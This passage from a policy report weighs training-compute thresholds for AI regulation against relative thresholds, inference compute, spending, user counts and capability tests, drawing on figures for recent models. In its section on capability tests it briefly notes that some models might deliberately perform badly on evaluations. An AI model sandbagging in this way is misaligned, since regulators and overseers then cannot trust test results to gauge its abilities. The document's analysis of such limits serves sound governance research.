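Past counts were less steady than the medians suggest. In tests of the method on earlier years, the median was nine for both 2021 and 2022, but the actual number within a factor of ten was 19 in 2021 and 16 in 2022.

The usual objection to a relative threshold is that a developer cannot know it in advance. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers can prepare better for their duties if they know early that a law will apply to them. A relative threshold gives up part of this advantage, since a rival may release a larger model halfway through a training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would fix the threshold for three months at a time, but a large run can take longer than that.

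A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would create less uncertainty than it seems to, because it can only rise. A developer who plans to stay below it today will still be below it on the day of release. The uncertainty falls on developers above the threshold, who may prepare for duties that then lapse, possibly abruptly. Before Grok-3, the threshold would have been about 5 x 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute. Grok-3's release would have raised it to 4.6 x 10^25, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 x 10^25 each, would have fallen below it. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate, only six are above the new threshold.

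The more serious drawback of a relative rule is that it keeps the number of regulated models steady by exempting increasingly capable ones. A model is no less capable after the threshold rises above it. If the largest runs now take 6 x 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 6 x 10^26, and a company could train a model with more compute than Grok-3, and with better methods, without any extra duties.

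A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would also depend on one number that the run's developer may want to hide or inflate. If the leading developer kept its largest run secret, smaller competitors would face duties that the rule should have lifted, and if it exaggerated the total, it could free its own smaller models. The Top500's entry speed is less sensitive to a few missing machines because it depends on the 500th. Adding the two Chinese exascale machines that nobody submitted would have moved the cutoff by only two places. Basing the threshold on the tenth-largest run would similarly make it much harder for a single company to move, though the regulator would then need reliable figures for ten runs.

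## Whether training compute still indicates risk

A training-compute threshold is useful only if models trained with more compute are generally more dangerous, no matter how a legislature updates it. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, and newer models now make it possible to partly check each side's claims.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but think it is the best measure available for deciding which models regulators should examine. They argue that models trained with more compute predict text with smaller errors, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, because criminals can use it for more purposes and more people rely on it.

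None of these links is exact, and the inaccuracies add up. Suppose that each link had a correlation of 0.8 and that nothing else connected compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

0.8 x 0.8 x 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real figures. But a measure like this could say something useful about a large group of models and still be a poor guide to any one of them.

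Training compute is still useful partly because it is known early enough for the developer to protect the model against theft. A cloud company can check roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger only the cheaper duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results would then determine which costly safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of studying a site in detail only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Most other rules, including those on copyright, privacy and discrimination in hiring, would not depend on compute.

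### The case against

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models and so has a commercial interest in the rules. Cohere made the same case to policymakers in a primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The primer takes its main evidence from Hooker's essay, so the two count as one body of evidence.

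Hooker's best-known evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results for freely available models. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Many larger models scored below the best small one. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B.

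These comparisons use the number of parameters, whereas the laws count training operations. CSET's *Scaling AI* points out that a small model can beat a larger one if its developer trains it for longer on more data, and recommends comparing models by training compute. The European Commission's short formula for training compute is 6 x parameters x tokens, so two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in compute if one is trained on far more tokens.

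| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 | 0.37 | 3.9 x 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15 | 7.2 x 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 x 10^24 |

BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about half the compute, so its poor results are unsurprising. Falcon is an exception to the link between compute and performance, because it took five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and still performed worse. Llama 3 8B came out seven months later, though, and by then Meta had better data and methods.

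A smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that a company that spends heavily on running a model saves money by training a smaller one on more data. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more data than Llama 2 70B, which raised the training compute even though the model stayed the same size.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, but not when it will acquire a particular ability. Models' coding ability has improved fairly predictably over a ten-billion-fold range of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Nobody could therefore show that a new danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler accept much of this argument, which counts more against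 choosing a particular threshold than against using compute to sort models.

Cohere adds that risk depends on much besides capability. A model that searches a historical archive and a similar model that summarises hospital patients' notes can do very different amounts of harm. Training data can contain hate speech or private information, and safety training can make one model much less dangerous than another of the same size. Cohere compares using a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without considering whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire.

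This is right about everyday harms, which is why the EU regulates hiring software and medical devices by their use. The thresholds are for rarer and larger harms, such as help with weapons, which lawmakers expect to come from the most capable models. Hooker doubts these priorities because present models already do harm and governments have few technical staff, and data on compute can't settle that disagreement.

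The two sides nearly agree about compute thresholds for biological models. Hooker notes that the models near or above the 10^23-operation threshold in Biden's order did not seem clearly more dangerous than their predecessors. Heim and Koessler are also unsure that such a threshold makes sense, because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on the quality of their data.

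### Models of 2025 and 2026

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to the critics, conceded that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but said the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description when GPT-4 was the leading model, but it stopped being true of OpenAI's models in 2025.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that summer, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

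Larger runs still improved models. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimated from eight Llama 3 models how much test results improve with pre-training compute, and found GPT-4.5 on or above that trend. The estimate assumes that a trend in one company's models also holds for another's. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had found ways to improve its models with less compute in the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up those stages.

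Ranking models by training compute can put a less capable model above a more capable one, as it does with GPT-5. That would be a serious fault in a ranking like the Top500, but a threshold only has to separate the most capable models from the rest.

By that standard the European figure had already begun to fail. In March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed eight examples of the most capable models. At least three of them probably took less than 10^25 operations:

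- DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 x 10^24, counting both V3's pre-training and the later training in reasoning.
- Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 x 10^24.
- Alibaba's QwQ-32B took about 3.5 x 10^24 before its reinforcement learning, if Alibaba used as much data as for its larger Qwen 2.5 72B.

These three models were not the strongest of the eight, and nobody had shown that they were dangerous. But the AI Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission would have had to designate these three individually. The American threshold of 10^26 did worse on this measure, since only xAI's Grok-3 had a known estimate above it.

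Models released in 2026 are much harder to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of general capability in September (*AI software progress*), but its training compute is not public. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 x 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since 2023, they would reach about twelve times that in December 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly, or developers have stopped revealing their size.

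Epoch AI estimates the training compute of leading models from their test scores when developers don't disclose it, so using those estimates to show that compute predicts scores would be circular. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that results on two benchmarks rose with compute, though newer models such as R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount. The comparison left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, for lack of estimates. The link between compute and capability is thus well supported among models with known compute, but nobody outside the companies can test it on the leading models of 2026.

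### Computing after pre-training

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Companies train models to do this through reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. OpenAI reported that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with more compute for either reinforcement learning or answering.

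Legal totals leave out the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training. Each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A hundredfold increase at the time of use would then equal

10^(2 x 0.7) ≈ 25

times as much pre-training.

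The rule is rough, and extra compute helps some tasks far more than others. It helps most with tasks where the model can check its work, such as mathematics and programming, and with long tasks that people solve step by step. Many methods also stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute, although developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make good use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small o1-mini.

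Pre-training has continued to scale beyond GPT-4, as Grok-3 showed, although reports suggested it had stalled near that size when Ord wrote in early 2025. But the computing used to run models has also become more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none of them imposes duties based on the computing done when a model is used. It did not cover California and New York, whose thresholds also count training compute. The EU does require providers above its threshold to report serious incidents after release, but the training total decides whether that duty applies. A threshold can therefore understate what a model will be able to do in practice, a problem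 that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also warns policymakers about.

Adding use to the total would not work well, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. Each token takes two operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about

2 x 37 x 10^9 x 100,000 = 7.4 x 10^15 FLOP.

V3's pre-training took as much compute as about 450 million such answers. Adding one answer to the training compute would therefore barely change the total, while adding every user's answers would mostly measure how popular the model was. Ord similarly objects that the present thresholds regulate potentially dangerous models, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how a model was used.

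Ord suggests that the law could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from using a lot of compute when they run. This would complicate the law and leave room for argument about which models qualify. Reasoning training has since become common among leading models, so this change would now come close to lowering the threshold for all of them.

Heim and Koessler had proposed a simpler allowance for later improvements, setting the threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be. They expected these improvements to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They wrote before o1 came out, and their expectation now looks too low for mathematics and programming.

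Cost partly limits the problem, because pre-training is a one-off expense while extra compute at the time of use costs money on every task. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Heavy users may need to rent chips, so *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that governments could require cloud companies to identify their customers.

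### Opposite incentives

Supercomputer operators gain publicity from a high Top500 figure, whereas AI developers have fewer legal duties if their training-compute figure falls below a threshold. This difference in incentives affects which of the Top500's faults a regulator should expect in a compute threshold.

| Fault in the Top500's history | Does it carry over to a compute threshold? |
|---|---|
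| Manufacturers padded the list with extra entries | No, because nobody gains from having more regulated models |
| A site might overstate its speed | In reverse, since the danger is an understated total |
| Owners of fast machines did not submit them | Yes, and more strongly, because silence can also avoid duties |
| Buyers favoured features that raised the score | In reverse, since developers gain from improvements that the count omits |
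| The test became less like the work it stood for | Yes, whatever anyone's incentives |

Developers can make a model more capable without adding compute that counts toward a threshold, so a low figure, even if reported accurately, does not prove that a model is weak. Cohere warned that static thresholds would encourage companies to look for such gains. Companies would look for most of them anyway, because a model that does more with less compute is cheaper.

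The incentive to underreport compute is also strongest for a company just above the threshold that has no other reason to do the tests the law requires. A company whose model used a hundred times the threshold could not plausibly claim to be below it. Companies also withhold compute figures for commercial reasons. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, seven months before Biden's order, and cited competition and safety.

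The export rules also rewarded a low figure, but a chip maker has to tell customers how fast its product is, so Nvidia could not have hidden the H800's speed from the government and still sold the chip on its merits. An AI company's customers can judge a model by using it, so they don't need to know its training compute.

Rivals in a supercomputer ranking also have a reason to challenge a false claim, since it can push their own machines down the list. If an AI developer understates its training compute, it does its competitors little harm that they could see, so a regulator can't count on them to report it.

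### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger that fits the purpose of the rule. They also consider when a trigger's value becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The main candidate triggers do well on different criteria.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Partly, through cloud companies | Misses improvements from other sources |
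| Developer's staff or revenue | Yes | Often, from company accounts | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| Developer's spending on compute | Roughly | Partly, through suppliers | Includes the cost of serving customers |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Cannot prove that an ability is absent |
| Number of users | No | Partly | Misses models used only inside a company |

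Capability tests come closest to measuring danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Heim and Koessler list the difficulties of putting such thresholds into law. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and testers can miss abilities that a model has. Companies can choose favourable tests, and some models might deliberately do badly. One general score would not be enough either, since GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

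Capability is also a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds do not express how likely or severe a harm would be. Capability tests can still supplement training compute, much as HPCG supplements LINPACK without replacing it.

Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better training methods. A model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4 if reaching the same result with GPT-4's methods would take four times as many operations as GPT-4's training did. They advised regulators against using it, because the adjustment depends on the test chosen and requires information that companies keep secret.

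Bommasani and colleagues caution against basing rules on general measures of a developer's size, such as the number of employees. Such rules could miss DeepSeek, a small company with an influential model, and cover a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI. Spending on AI computing is a more specific measure. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. A spending test would have captured growth that the training-compute total missed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this approach. It reports research that found the largest advances in training methods had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

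But a spending threshold would become outdated quickly too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about 90 times the 2023 rate. Part of the money pays for answering customers' questions, so a spending threshold would have to separate research from serving customers.

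The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a faulty model could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses it for online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. But the number is known only after release, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download may never know it. A user threshold would also have missed the internal research model involved in OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

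Hooker proposes combining several measures into an index of risk and examining the top 5 to 10% of models each year, with separate groups for different types of model. The EU's poverty line is also relative, set at 60% of median income. An index would depend less on any one measure, but somebody would have to choose the weights. The number of models examined would also depend on how many the regulator counts, since the top 5% of 300 models is 15, while the top 5% of 1,000 is 50. Padding the count with minor models would therefore bring more models under scrutiny, whereas it hardly matters under a fixed threshold.

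Adding criteria to a compute threshold can widen or narrow a law's reach, depending on whether a model or company has to meet one criterion or all of them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, so adding a criterion brings more models under the rule. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that pass both the compute and the revenue tests, so adding another test exempts more companies.

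Bommasani and colleagues also warn of "null compliance", in which companies decide that a law doesn't apply to them and regulators cannot tell whether they are right, and they cite an earlier AI rule in New York. Criteria that need judgement, such as an index of risk, leave more room for this than a count of training compute, which a cloud company's records can at least partly confirm.
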